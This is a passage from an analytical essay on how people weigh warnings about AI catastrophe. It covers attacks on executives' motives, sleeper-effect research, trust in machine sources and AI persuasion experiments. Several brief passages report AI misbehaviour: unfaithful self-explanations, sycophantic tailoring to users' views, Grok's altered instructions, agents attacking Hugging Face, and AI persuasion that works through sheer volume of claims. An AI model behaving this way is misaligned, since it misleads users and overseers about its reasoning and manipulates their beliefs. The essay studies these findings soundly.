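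His claim is thus about the effect of the warnings, and he gives no sales or investment figures to support it. His own research may count against it. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. Companies seem to prefer to reassure customers when they pay for advertising. But investors might respond differently, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares when he wrote.

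Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, makes all three charges on the website of the British campaign group Pull the Plug. He calls the warnings "criti-hype", by which he means exaggerated self-criticism that promotes a technology. He also criticizes the message, objecting that Coxon gave little detail about how AI would wipe out humanity, and somebody else's record, citing Bill Gates's 2004 prediction that spam would disappear within two years. Jones himself calls the existential threat "very real" and gives the example of rogue AI building bioweapons. He worries that exaggeration and suspected motives will stop people from believing in it.

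Alexander thinks all three versions are clearly false. He replies that researchers outside the companies are just as concerned, that company leaders were worried before they had companies, and that a plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb".

The first reply is right that concern is common among academics, although the survey it cites can't show that they are as worried as company staff. But some of its witnesses are less independent than it suggests. Hinton worked at Google for a decade, Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and Christiano and Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, so all four may have kept beliefs they picked up from colleagues. Kokotajlo did risk $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a promise not to criticize the company when he left in 2024, which is good evidence that he was sincere.

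Concern among academics also doesn't show that executives are sincere, since an advertiser can exploit a fear that other people honestly hold. But it does limit how far accusing executives of insincerity can weaken the case for concern. Suppose a listener puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 5%, then gives an executive's warning a likelihood ratio of 4 and an independent academic's a ratio of 3. Together, the warnings raise her estimate to about 39%. If she then becomes convinced that the executive would have warned regardless of the facts, his ratio falls to 1 and her estimate falls to about 14%. She has no reason to return to 5%, because the academic's warning still counts as evidence.

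The second reply is the strongest against the idea that executives invented the danger to sell a product. Alexander links to a 62-page record of a conversation about AI risk between Amodei, Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, when Amodei didn't work in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei said on a podcast that he feared a race in which companies neglected safety. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was announced, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

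But the same history raises the suspicion of knowledge bias. Someone who already feared AI in 2013 might interpret almost any later development as confirmation, so his warning in 2026 is weaker evidence about recent models than a former skeptic's would be. Amodei could also have been sincere in 2013 and still emphasize the danger more today because it impresses investors.

Whether a plot would be foolish depends on which version is alleged. Frightening customers is a risky way to sell them something, particularly when AI is already deeply unpopular, as Serazio notes. But companies do sometimes adopt bad marketing plans, so the risk makes the charge less likely to be true without refuting it.

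Warning of catastrophe to distract people from AI's immediate harms would also be a poor plan, because it doesn't seem to work. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three experiments with 10,800 people in total. Headlines about catastrophic risks from AI made participants more concerned about those risks, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments measured public concern, not what newspapers cover or legislators work on, where time and space are more limited.

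Regulatory capture would make commercial sense, because large companies can often afford to comply with rules that small ones can't, and may profit from them. We can test this version of the charge by asking whom a company's proposed rules would burden. A license that only existing companies could afford would look like capture. Speed limits on recursive self-improvement would constrain the leading companies first, which counts against the charge. But as Karpf objected, they could also help a leader stay ahead. Even if Amodei wanted to protect his lead, that would be a good reason to examine his proposed law closely, but a much weaker reason to think AI is safe.

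Alexander is connected to the dispute because he and Kokotajlo both helped write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI may destroy humanity. Readers therefore have some reason to check whether he chose his examples fairly. They can read the 2013 conversation themselves rather than take his word for it.

### Attacks on the skeptics

People who fear AI catastrophe use source derogation too. Alexander remarks in parentheses that LeCun, the one "godfather of AI" who isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. He doesn't say the money explains LeCun's opinion, but readers will probably conclude that it does.

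Anyone who accepts Amodei's early statements as evidence of his sincerity should accept LeCun's too. LeCun was publicly dismissing fears of an AI takeover years before he left Meta in 2025 to start his own company, so starting the company can't be why he holds that opinion. He did work for Meta at the time, which had its own reasons to want the public calm. But his views on the danger are also consistent with his long-standing technical view that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence.

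Huang's case is different because his opinion rests mostly on his authority. If he gives no argument for a "zero chance" of the world ending by 2030, listeners have only his judgment to go on, so it is reasonable to consider what he sells when deciding whether to trust it.

### Telling a dismissal from a criticism

Criticism of a source is relevant to the extent that the claim depends on the source's word. When Coxon reports what AI developers privately believe, most listeners have only his honesty to rely on, so evidence that he had lied would be a serious objection. Hinton's argument about subgoals depends less on his honesty, because an engineer could test parts of it without trusting him.

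People can miss this difference. *Toward an experimental account of argumentation* describes two experiments on personal attacks in dialogues. The researchers expected people to find an abusive attack less unreasonable when it looked like a challenge to the other speaker's authority, even if that speaker had never appealed to authority. "Who made you the expert?" is beside the point if the other person has just given an argument that anyone can check, even though it sounds like a fair question.

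An accusation should also be specific enough that evidence could disprove it. "Amodei supports this rule because it exempts his company" would be false if the rule contained no exemption. The accusation that executives are advertising when they warn about AI and hiding the danger when they don't is much harder to refute. An executive's statements can't be evidence for an accusation that would fit anything they said.

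Critics who are suspicious of only one side are probably defending an opinion. *Establishing a taxonomy of potential hazards associated with communicating medical science* lists this among the tactics people use against scientists, in which opponents question the scientists' qualifications but not those of people who claim the opposite. Someone who thinks Amodei's stock options discredit him should be equally suspicious of Huang's.

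Researchers could measure this bias by telling participants about an executive's financial stake and asking how much it should count against his opinion on AI risk. Half would answer before learning whether he thinks AI is dangerous, and half afterwards. If both people who fear AI and skeptics excused the stake only when they knew he shared their view, they would be judging it based on whether they agreed with him.

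A rude critic can have a good point, so tone is a poor guide to whether a criticism is fair. In interviews for *Public backlash against science communicators*, people who communicate science to the public distinguished critics' arguments from their tone. They accepted some criticisms as legitimate, such as the charge that a researcher had gone too far into activism, but rejected those based on conspiracy theories. They were judging their own critics, so they may have been too strict.

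Rudeness may mostly harm the critic. *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism* combines four experiments in which people argued about science on social media. Hostile language from a science denier made almost no difference to the audience's attitudes, but speakers on both sides seemed considerably less competent when hostile. Jones may therefore lose some credibility by calling the people he criticizes "childish hype men", but his question about who would profit from a new law still deserves an answer.

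## Does a discounted warning gain force with time?

Someone who dismisses Amodei's essay as a sales pitch may still remember its argument a month later, when the suspicion about its author has faded. The warning could then become more persuasive than it was at first, which psychologists call the sleeper effect. They have argued for decades about whether this effect exists. It probably does, but it is small, and experimenters produced it under conditions that few AI warnings meet.

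### From a wartime film to the Yale students

Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield came across the effect while studying how the US Army's *Why We Fight* films changed soldiers' opinions. They questioned some soldiers five days after a film and others nine weeks after it, and compared both groups with soldiers who had not seen it. On some questions, viewers differed more from non-viewers after nine weeks than after five days, which was odd because people usually drift back toward their old opinions. In a 1949 book, the three researchers offered several explanations. The most influential was that soldiers had at first suspected the army's motives, and later remembered what the film said but not where they had heard it.

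They couldn't test this properly, because the film had only one source. Hovland and Weiss could, because their students had read identical articles from sources they trusted and sources they distrusted. Four weeks later, the students answered the opinion questions again. The table shows the net percentage of cases in which opinion moved toward the article's conclusion during those four weeks. A minus sign means more opinions moved away than toward it.

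| Article | Trusted source | Distrusted source |
|---|---|---|
| Antihistamines | −6.5% | +6.7% |
| Atomic submarines | −16.0% | +13.9% |
| Steel shortage | −11.4% | +15.4% |
| Movie theaters | −9.7% | −6.7% |
| All four | −10.7% | +7.4% |

Right after reading, the net gain for trusted sources was 16.4 points larger than for distrusted ones. Four weeks later, the two were practically level, with net gains since before the experiment of 12.3% for trusted sources and 14.0% for distrusted ones. The rise for distrusted sources over those weeks was small, a net 9 cases out of 122. But news about steel or submarines is unlikely to have caused it, since a general shift in opinion would have helped one of each article's two opposing versions and hurt the other.

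Four weeks later, students could still name the distrusted source in 55% of cases where they had initially disagreed with it or had no opinion, and in 77% of cases where they had agreed with it. Hovland and Weiss concluded that the effect only requires people to stop thinking of a distrusted source when someone asks them about the topic, even if they can still remember it.

If that is right, a reminder should bring the distrust back. Herbert Kelman and Hovland tested this in 1953. Just before asking participants for their opinions again, they reminded some of them who the speaker was. Kumkale and Albarracín later converted the results to effect sizes in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*. Agreement with the distrusted speaker rose by 0.11 standard deviations among participants who weren't reminded and fell by 0.21 among those who were. The direction fits the prediction, but judging by the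 confidence intervals, the difference could be chance.

### Gaining ground or only catching up

Researchers distinguish two versions of the effect, and only one, the absolute sleeper effect, means that people come to believe a message they had discounted. For example, a comparison group that reads nothing might stay at 50 on a 100-point scale of opinions about AI. If people who read a warning from a distrusted executive average 50 immediately afterwards and 55 six weeks later, the warning has gained force.

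In a relative sleeper effect, the gap between the distrusted executive and a trusted scientist narrows because the scientist's warning becomes less persuasive over time. If the scientist's readers have an average worry score of 60 at first and 54 six weeks later, while the executive's readers stay at 52, the gap shrinks from 8 points to 2, although neither group has become more worried.

A third pattern can look like an absolute sleeper effect. If readers dislike the executive so much that his warning pushes them from 50 down to 45, they may return to 50 as their annoyance fades. Researchers count this as a boomerang effect wearing off. To tell these patterns apart, an experiment needs a group that receives no message. The Yale experiment and many later ones had no such group.

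### Why a message might outlast its source

Psychologists have proposed three explanations, all based on memory. Under the forgetting hypothesis, people forget the discounting cue (the information that gave them a reason to reject the message) but remember the message. Under the dissociation hypothesis, which Hovland and Weiss adopted, people remember both but gradually lose the connection between them. A reader might remember an argument about AI agents taking over computer networks, and remember distrusting Amodei, but forget that the argument was his.

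In 1988, Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988), in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, proposed a third explanation, differential decay. They treated the message and the cue as two communications that push opinion in opposite directions and wear off at different speeds:

shift in opinion = (effect of message × share remaining) − (effect of cue × share remaining)

Suppose an argument alone would raise a reader's concern by 10 points, and learning about the author's stake lowers it by 10. The initial shift is zero. If 60% of the argument's effect and 20% of the cue's effect remain a month later, the shift is

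(10 × 0.6) − (10 × 0.2) = 4

The effect disappears if the argument and the cue fade at the same speed, or if the cue is weak. If the cue takes only 3 points off the argument's 10, the reader is 7 points more concerned at first. A month later the shift is 6 − 0.6 = 5.4, so the warning has lost force. An absolute sleeper effect therefore needs both an argument good enough to persuade people and a reason for doubt strong enough to cancel it.

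Pratkanis and colleagues thought the cue fades faster when it comes after the message, because earlier research suggested that what people learn first tends to have a more lasting effect. They also thought a discounted message gains force only if people haven't combined it with the cue into a single judgment. Someone who reads an essay with the author's stake in mind may remember it as a biased essay and be unable to recall its argument separately.

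The three explanations are hard to tell apart in practice. A person who can't name a source may have forgotten it completely or may just need a hint, and a reminder would restore the distrust in both cases. Kumkale and Albarracín suggest asking people to recall the source unaided and then to recognize it among alternatives. Someone who can't recall the source but can recognize it still has it in memory.

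### Failures, and a procedure that worked

For two decades after Kelman and Hovland's experiment, researchers mostly failed to find the absolute effect. Thomas Cook reviewed 13 experiments in 1971 and found little evidence for it. In 1974, Paulette Gillig and Anthony Greenwald published seven tests with 656 people and reported only the relative version. Another review from this period recommended that researchers give up and assume the effect did not exist.

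Charles Gruder, Cook and their colleagues replied in 1978 that most of these experiments had not met the four requirements for a fair test of the effect. The message must be persuasive by itself, the cue must completely cancel the message's influence, people must stop connecting the two over time, and this must happen before the message has stopped being persuasive.

The participants read a long message about the four-day work week and underlined its main arguments. After that, they learned from a note that the message was false, rated how trustworthy its source was, and gave their opinions. In the second experiment, agreement with the message later rose by 0.39 and 0.44 standard deviations in the groups given the two cues that had almost completely canceled its effect. It rose by only 0.05 in the group whose cue had suppressed the message least. At the end, at most 6% of participants in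 any of the five groups remembered the cue.

Pratkanis and colleagues ran 17 experiments to find out which parts of this procedure mattered. In the first 16, a total of 478 people read short messages on a computer about products or public policy, and the delay was only the time they took to get through some more screens. A sleeper effect appeared in the seventh experiment but did not appear when the team repeated that experiment almost exactly. Of 26 tests, 5 were significant, and in 4 of those the discounting cue came after the message.

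The last experiment repeated Gruder's procedure with a delay of six weeks. Agreement rose by 0.30 when the cue followed the message and fell by 0.08 when the cue came first. Pratkanis and colleagues concluded that the effect is reliable if people note the important arguments, then learn the reason for doubt, and immediately rate the source's trustworthiness.

Few newspaper readers do all this, but a side result from two experiments may still apply to them. Rating the source seemed to make people resist the message for a while, even when they considered the source trustworthy, perhaps because it reminded them that someone was trying to persuade them. A news story that discusses what Amodei stands to gain might have the same effect on readers who trust him.

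### The average of 72 data sets

Kumkale and Albarracín combined 72 data sets from 24 reports. Over an average delay of 18 days before the second measurement, agreement with messages from credible sources or with other cues for acceptance fell by 0.21 standard deviations. Agreement with discounted messages rose by 0.08, but opinions also moved by 0.08 in the groups that had received no message. On average, the effect was only relative, in that the gap between trusted and distrusted sources narrowed mainly because agreement with the trusted ones fell.

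Even so, right after reading a discounted message, people agreed with it more than people who had received no message did, by 0.19. Messages from credible sources were no more persuasive than the same messages with no source named. That supports Hovland and Weiss's guess that distrusted sources reduce persuasion more than trusted sources increase it, although people may assume that an unnamed source is credible.

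Results from individual experiments varied widely around this average. The next table shows the change over time in agreement with discounted messages, in standard deviations, by when the cue came and how able or willing people probably were to think about the arguments.

| | Cue before message | Cue after message |
|---|---|---|
| Message given once | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Message repeated | −0.06 | 0.24 |
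| Low personal relevance | −0.01 | 0.09 |
| High personal relevance | −0.06 | 0.26 |
| Little or moderate knowledge | −0.06 | 0.05 |
| High knowledge | 0.02 | 0.25 |

Discounted messages clearly gained force only when the cue came last and people had good reason or opportunity to think about the arguments. In those conditions, the average gain was about 0.25, significantly more than the change among people who received no message. This is the best evidence for an absolute sleeper effect, but it comes from a narrow set of experiments. Of the ten data sets that combined a late cue with high relevance, seven come from Gruder and his colleagues and two from an attempted replication by Pratkanis and colleagues. Eight of these nine used the message about the four-day work week.

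The kind of cue seemed to matter too. Agreement rose by 0.22 when the cue was a note saying that the message was false, but by only 0.02 when it was a distrusted source. Part of the difference is due to timing, since the notes always came after the message. But even when the distrusted source was named at the end, agreement rose by an average of only 0.09, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The classic account, in which people forget that a speaker was unreliable and come to believe the message, therefore has weaker support than the average of 0.25 suggests.

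Kumkale and Albarracín also found that messages gained more persuasive force over time when they had persuaded people less at first. This fits Gruder's requirement that the cue cancel the message's initial effect, but chance alone would produce some of this pattern. If a group's first score is too low by chance, the message will seem to have had little initial effect, and the group will seem to gain when its next score is closer to its real opinion. Kumkale and Albarracín acknowledge that the pattern is "perhaps a statistical necessity".

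The effect did not grow with longer delays, probably because people forget arguments as well as sources. So someone who dismissed an AI warning in 2023 is no more likely to have accepted it by 2026 just because three years have passed.

### When people remember the speaker instead

All this assumes that people remember arguments longer than they remember who made them. But voters, for example, may remember a candidate's manner long after forgetting the policies. In *How people can become persuaded by weak messages presented by credible communicators*, Albarracín, Kumkale and Poyner-Del Vento (2017) tested whether a source can have a sleeper effect of its own.

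In their first experiment, 215 students read two ads for an invented party in a campus election. Some read about impressive candidates with weak proposals, such as spending unused tuition fees on student government banquets, while others read about unimpressive candidates with strong proposals, such as financial support for students with good grades. Both combinations left students close to neutral. The experimenters then asked questions that directed each student's attention to either the candidates or the proposals, and measured opinions again about 45 minutes later.

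Students who had focused on the better part of the campaign became more favorable. On an 11-point scale, their support rose by 0.40 points if that part was the impressive candidates and by 0.55 if it was the strong proposals. Support fell by 0.53 among students who had focused on the unimpressive candidates behind strong proposals. A smaller second experiment, with 74 students, gave similar results, except that support in this last group stayed level. Students in that experiment also recalled more of whichever part they had focused on.

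A third experiment used a one-week delay and a subject people already had opinions about, Turkey's membership of the European Union. Turkish students read weak arguments for membership attributed to a professor. Those who rated his expertise and trustworthiness moved 0.44 points further in favor over the week, while those who did not rate him hardly changed.

Albarracín and colleagues also reanalyzed the older experiments. Discounted messages became 0.13 standard deviations more persuasive over time when the description of the source was brief, but gained nothing when it was long. People may therefore find it harder to separate a message from a speaker with a memorable story.

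In a later study, *Reviving the Sleeper Effect*, Riffat (2024) tried to produce the traditional effect but did not find the predicted rise after a week. Riffat recruited 200 people online and varied the credibility of the cue, whether it came before or after the message, and whether people read the message once or twice. Riffat attributes the missing rise to standardizing the attitude measure. Standardizing can hide a change if it gives every session the same average, so the result is only weak evidence against the effect.

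Other researchers now use the sleeper effect to explain how false stories survive correction. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, a study of warning labels on fake news, suggests that readers may stop connecting a story with its "disputed" label and come to believe the story again. *The continued influence effect and situation models* assumes that a source's influence fades. Its experimenters waited 45 minutes so that a source revealed late would no longer affect people's judgments. That assumption calls for caution, because in the campus election the source became more influential over 45 minutes when students had been thinking about it.

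### Do AI warnings meet the conditions?

None of these experiments used a warning about AI, and their conditions differ from how people usually hear such warnings, most clearly in that people usually learn the source first. A television interviewer introduces Hinton before he speaks, a newspaper puts "Godfather of AI" in the headline, and Coxon's name appeared above his post on X. In the meta-analysis, discounted messages gained no force over time on average when the cue came first, even among people who knew a lot about the subject or had a stake in it.

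The speaker is also often inseparable from the claim. Hovland and Weiss expected no sleeper effect in such cases, because people think of the communicator whenever they think about the issue. Anyone who follows the debate about AI catastrophe probably thinks of Yudkowsky in this way. Coxon's case is more extreme because his main claim is about what people at his former companies believe, so a reader who forgets that it came from an insider also forgets the reason to believe it.

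After a warning, news coverage keeps naming the speaker. In a 1972 experiment by Weber, agreement with a discounted message fell by 0.76 standard deviations over seven weeks when the message had named its source 22 times, but hardly changed when it had named the source twice. This difference had not appeared after three weeks, so the evidence is only suggestive. People who distrust Amodei are reminded of him whenever Anthropic is in the news, much as Kelman and Hovland reminded their participants of the source.

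Many listeners may not distrust the speaker enough for a warning to gain force later. In the Annenberg survey, Americans on average rated AI scientists' trustworthiness almost exactly neutral. A listener with mild doubts is partly persuaded at once, and that persuasion will probably fade. Based on the experiments, when people trust the speaker, as many trust Hinton, persuasion should fall by about 0.21 standard deviations within a few weeks. Senators who found his briefing alarming may be less alarmed by the time they vote on a bill. For campaigners with popular messengers, this decline matters more than a possible delayed gain from unpopular ones.

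The conditions are most likely to hold when the reason for doubt arrives late. Someone might read all of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, find the passage about swarms of AI agents convincing, and learn from a critic a day later that Amodei's company would benefit from the rules he wants. The same could happen to viewers who learn only at the end of a video that a campaign group paid for it, or to someone who hears an argument from a friend and then finds out it came from Yudkowsky's book. If these people later forget the reason for doubt, the argument could regain some of its force. The largest average rise in the meta-analysis would be 5 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 20, about 3 points more than among people who had read nothing.

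Such readers would also need to have thought carefully about the arguments. In the meta-analysis, the gain was close to zero among people with little or moderate knowledge of the subject. The 2023 statement gave no arguments, so anyone who dismissed it because company executives had signed it had only its claim to remember.

A person who rejected a warning in June 2026 and accepted it in September may also have changed their mind because of the attack on Hugging Face in July. Albarracín and colleagues faced the same problem in Turkey, where the news was full of stories about the European Union, so they included a group that read no message. A test with AI warnings would need that group and others that learn about the speaker's stake before the warning, after it or not at all. It would also need far more people than the typical sleeper effect experiment, which had 27 in a group. If answers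 on the two occasions correlate as they did in the older experiments, researchers would need about 630 people in each of the two groups they compare to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rise of 0.25 from a background change of 0.08.

Discounted reassurance could gain force in the same way if it comes with an argument. People who dismiss LeCun because he runs an AI company may later remember his case that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence. Huang's claim of "zero chance" gives people much less to remember once they no longer associate it with him.

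## What happens when the warning comes from an AI system?

Hinton, Coxon and Huang all have reputations to protect and reasons to want people to believe them. A chatbot that produces a warning about AI has neither in the ordinary sense, although the company that trained it has both. Some people will trust the chatbot as a neutral machine, and others will dismiss it as a program that doesn't understand what it writes. Researchers have found both attitudes, but also that an AI's arguments can be about as persuasive when readers know an AI wrote them as when they don't.

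### The machine heuristic

The machine heuristic is the rule of thumb that machines are more accurate and less biased than people. The communication researcher Sundar (2008) used it in *The MAIN Model* to explain an experiment he had run with Clifford Nass. Participants read identical online news stories, but some were told that news editors had selected them, some that the computer had, and some that other users had. They rated the stories higher in quality when they thought the computer had selected them than when they thought editors had, presumably because a computer has no ideology. However, they liked the stories best when they thought other users had selected them.

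In Sundar's account, people use a rule like this only if something brings it to mind, they already believe it, and it seems relevant. An interface that looks like a machine brings it to mind. A human face, voice or personality weakens it, because users start to feel they are dealing with a social being. That feeling may make emotional conversations more credible, but users then assume the system is less objective. Today's chatbots combine both kinds of cue, since users know they are machines but they chat like people.

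In *Machine Heuristic*, Sundar and Kim (2019) had 160 people book a flight through a chat agent, either human or machine, which asked for their credit card number. Participants were more willing to give the number to the machine. According to Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information*, this was true only of those who believed strongly in the superiority of machines, while the others treated both agents alike.

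Trusting a machine with a credit card number is different from believing what it says about extinction. The travelers may only have assumed that a machine wouldn't gossip or steal, which they could do without judging how much it knew. Sundar also warned that the people who run a machine may have the motives the machine lacks.

### Distrust of algorithms

People can also lose faith in machines quickly. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had participants choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts were less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

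Other researchers found the opposite where people had not seen the algorithm fail. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported that people followed numerical advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. The same year, Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann found that people trust algorithms less with tasks that seem subjective, such as recommending a joke, than with tasks that seem objective.

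Researchers have tried to reconcile these findings in two recent meta-analyses. One covers more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan. Its coauthor Jackson Lu says in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than humans and the decision doesn't need to be tailored to an individual. The other, by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), combines 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people and finds a small average aversion to AI among consumers (d = −0.21). Zehnle and colleagues argue that this aversion depends heavily on context, is changing rapidly and is often an artifact of how researchers study it.

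An estimate of the chance of extinction is the same for everyone, so it meets Lu's second condition. Whether it meets the first depends on how people see the question. Someone who sees it as a calculation may expect a machine to do it well, while someone who sees it as a judgment about human institutions may prefer a person. Most people who use chatbots have also seen them make mistakes, which could reduce their trust in an answer about extinction even if those mistakes were about recipes or football scores.

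### Does an AI label weaken a message?

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have favored labels on AI-generated content, partly in the hope that readers will examine it more critically. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested such labels with 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each participant read one of four messages that OpenAI's GPT-4o had written in favor of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told a third of participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told another third that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

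The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The gain was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human label, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .27), and almost the same as with no label (a 0.11-point difference). About 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it, so the small differences weren't due to people ignoring the labels. Older participants, however, responded less favorably to the AI label than to the human one.

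The experiment doesn't rule out a modest penalty for the AI label. Its confidence interval includes a loss of up to 2.89 points relative to the human label, which would be 30% of the average gain. Gallegos and colleagues also used evidence-based messages on subjects few people had firm views about, and described the AI as an expert. A source described as "a chatbot" might have done worse, particularly with a message that relied on authority or personal experience.

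Some studies have found clearer penalties. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people rated an adviser as less competent once they learned it was an AI, but thought no less of the advice and were just as willing to use it. In another, people judged arguments less persuasive when they thought an AI had written them. But these judgments don't show whether the arguments changed anyone's opinion.

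### AI against human persuaders

Other experiments compare what AI systems and people write, which tests their skill at persuasion instead of their credibility.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference between language models and people. The average effect was g = 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09 (g is d with a correction for small samples). Results varied a good deal between studies. The search ended in May 2025, so the newest model included was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Seven of the twelve comparisons used a single fixed text instead of a conversation.

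Newer models did much better in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, run between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and many of the persuaders could win cash prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how many points each group moved opinions, compared with a chat about an unrelated subject, and how much further the AI systems moved them.

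| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans | AI's additional effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much information they provide. They wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted its effect, better than the number of accurate claims did.

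This may be because more claims give people more reasons, and make it more likely that at least one will appeal to a particular person. People may also take a large number of claims as a sign of a strong case, which is the kind of peripheral cue that Petty and his colleagues suspected in Chaiken's experiment.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. These effects had disappeared about four and a half months later. The effects on political opinions also faded. Among the 2,782 people the researchers questioned again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4.

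Nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine, so the results are weak evidence about trust in AI. They do show that a chatbot could persuade people without that trust if they don't know it is a chatbot. None of the proposals concerned extinction, but the AI's advantage was larger among people who knew little about the issue, and most people know little about AI catastrophe. A campaign on either side could use the same technique.

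### What can a model know about its own danger?

A language model is trained on much of what people have published about AI risk, so it can summarize Hinton's argument and LeCun's objections better than most people. This is expertise in Goldman's weaker sense, a command of the existing evidence and opinions.

Several studies give reasons to doubt that a model has the inside knowledge of itself that people might also expect it to have, like an eyewitness's knowledge of a crash. In 2023, Miles Turpin and his colleagues gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how one of its models added 36 and 59. The model combined a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit. When they asked how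 it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

Models may still have some self-knowledge. In a later Anthropic experiment, Jack Lindsey inserted a pattern representing a concept into a model's internal activity and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. The best models identified the concept about a fifth of the time. This limited ability concerns a model's current state. Even a model that could report its own workings perfectly would not know how a more capable successor would behave, or whether governments would stop it.

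A model's answers can also depend on how someone asks. Paul Röttger and his colleagues found in 2024 that models gave different answers to political questionnaires when the wording changed or when they no longer had to pick one of the listed options. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and his colleagues found that five AI assistants tended to adapt their answers to opinions the user had expressed. If this happens with questions about AI risk, a worried user and a skeptical one could each get answers that seem to confirm their view. Companies have since replaced the models in both studies, so researchers would need to test current ones. They could ask each model for the probability of extinction in many wordings, with and without a statement of the user's view, and report how much the answers vary.

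### Whose warning is it?

Developers influence a chatbot's answers through training and instructions that users don't normally see. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions. A developer could also make a chatbot more or less alarming about AI. If Anthropic's Claude warns of catastrophe, a listener who distrusts Amodei may suspect that it is repeating Anthropic's position. The same warning from Meta's chatbot would be harder to explain that way, since Zuckerberg considers the concerns overstated.

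Users also influence what a chatbot says. Someone can instruct a chatbot to describe how it would destroy humanity, then post a screenshot of the reply without the instruction. People who see only the screenshot may think the chatbot produced the warning unprompted.

Much of the rest comes from the training text, which includes scientific papers, newspaper articles and decades of science fiction about hostile machines. A chatbot that repeats Hinton's argument adds no evidence for it. Even chatbots from different companies aren't independent sources, because their training texts overlap.

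A listener could take the warning as a confession, a product feature or mere repetition, and should give it a different weight in each case. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the chatbot's answer reflects real knowledge of the danger, in which case it would warn if the danger were real and not otherwise. If the answer reflects only its training, it would warn 80% of the time either way. The likelihood ratio is

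(0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.82 / 0.72 = 1.14

The warning should raise her estimate of the danger from 5% to only 5.7%.

Human confessions are convincing partly because they can harm the person who makes them. An engineer who admits that his product is dangerous may lose his job, but it isn't clear that a chatbot has anything to lose. A chatbot's warning can also undermine trust in the chatbot. Some people trust machines because they think machines have no motives. If they accept a warning that AI systems have goals and might deceive people, they lose that reason for trusting the chatbot and may gain a reason to distrust it. Reassurance from a chatbot is also hard to assess, because a harmless system and a deceptive one could both claim to be safe.

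AI systems' actions are better evidence than what they write about themselves. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, is evidence of what agents can do whether or not anyone believes a chatbot's account of its intentions.

An experiment could test whether people judge a chatbot's warning differently when the danger is AI itself. Participants would read a warning about either AI or an engineered pandemic, and learn that either a chatbot or a human expert had written it. If the chatbot lost or gained credibility only when it warned about AI, people would be responding to its connection to the subject.

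### Which accounts need a speaker with motives?

The shortcut account is the easiest to extend to machines. People can apply the rule that computers are objective as quickly as the rule that experts are usually right, and neither rule requires them to think about what the source wants. The label experiment doesn't contradict this, because people may have considered an expert AI and a human expert about equally good.

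The Yale model's concept of expertise also applies to machines, but it defines trustworthiness in terms of the communicator's intent. Listeners who believe, rightly or wrongly, that a chatbot has intentions can judge it by that definition. For those who don't, Birnbaum and Stegner's idea of bias works better, since training can bias a chatbot's answers whether or not it has intentions.

Cultural cognition requires a source that seems to have values. People may infer a chatbot's values from its answers or from its owner, as Grok's users might from Elon Musk's politics. Participants in the experiments with colored shapes thought their sources were people. Repeating those experiments with sources identified as machines would show whether people also overrate machines that seem to share their politics.

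Epistemic vigilance applies only partly to AI systems. Listeners can check a machine's competence and the content of its claims, and Bayes' rule applies to a thermometer reading as well as to a witness's testimony. But checking content may not protect listeners much in a fast conversation. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up (r = 0.05).

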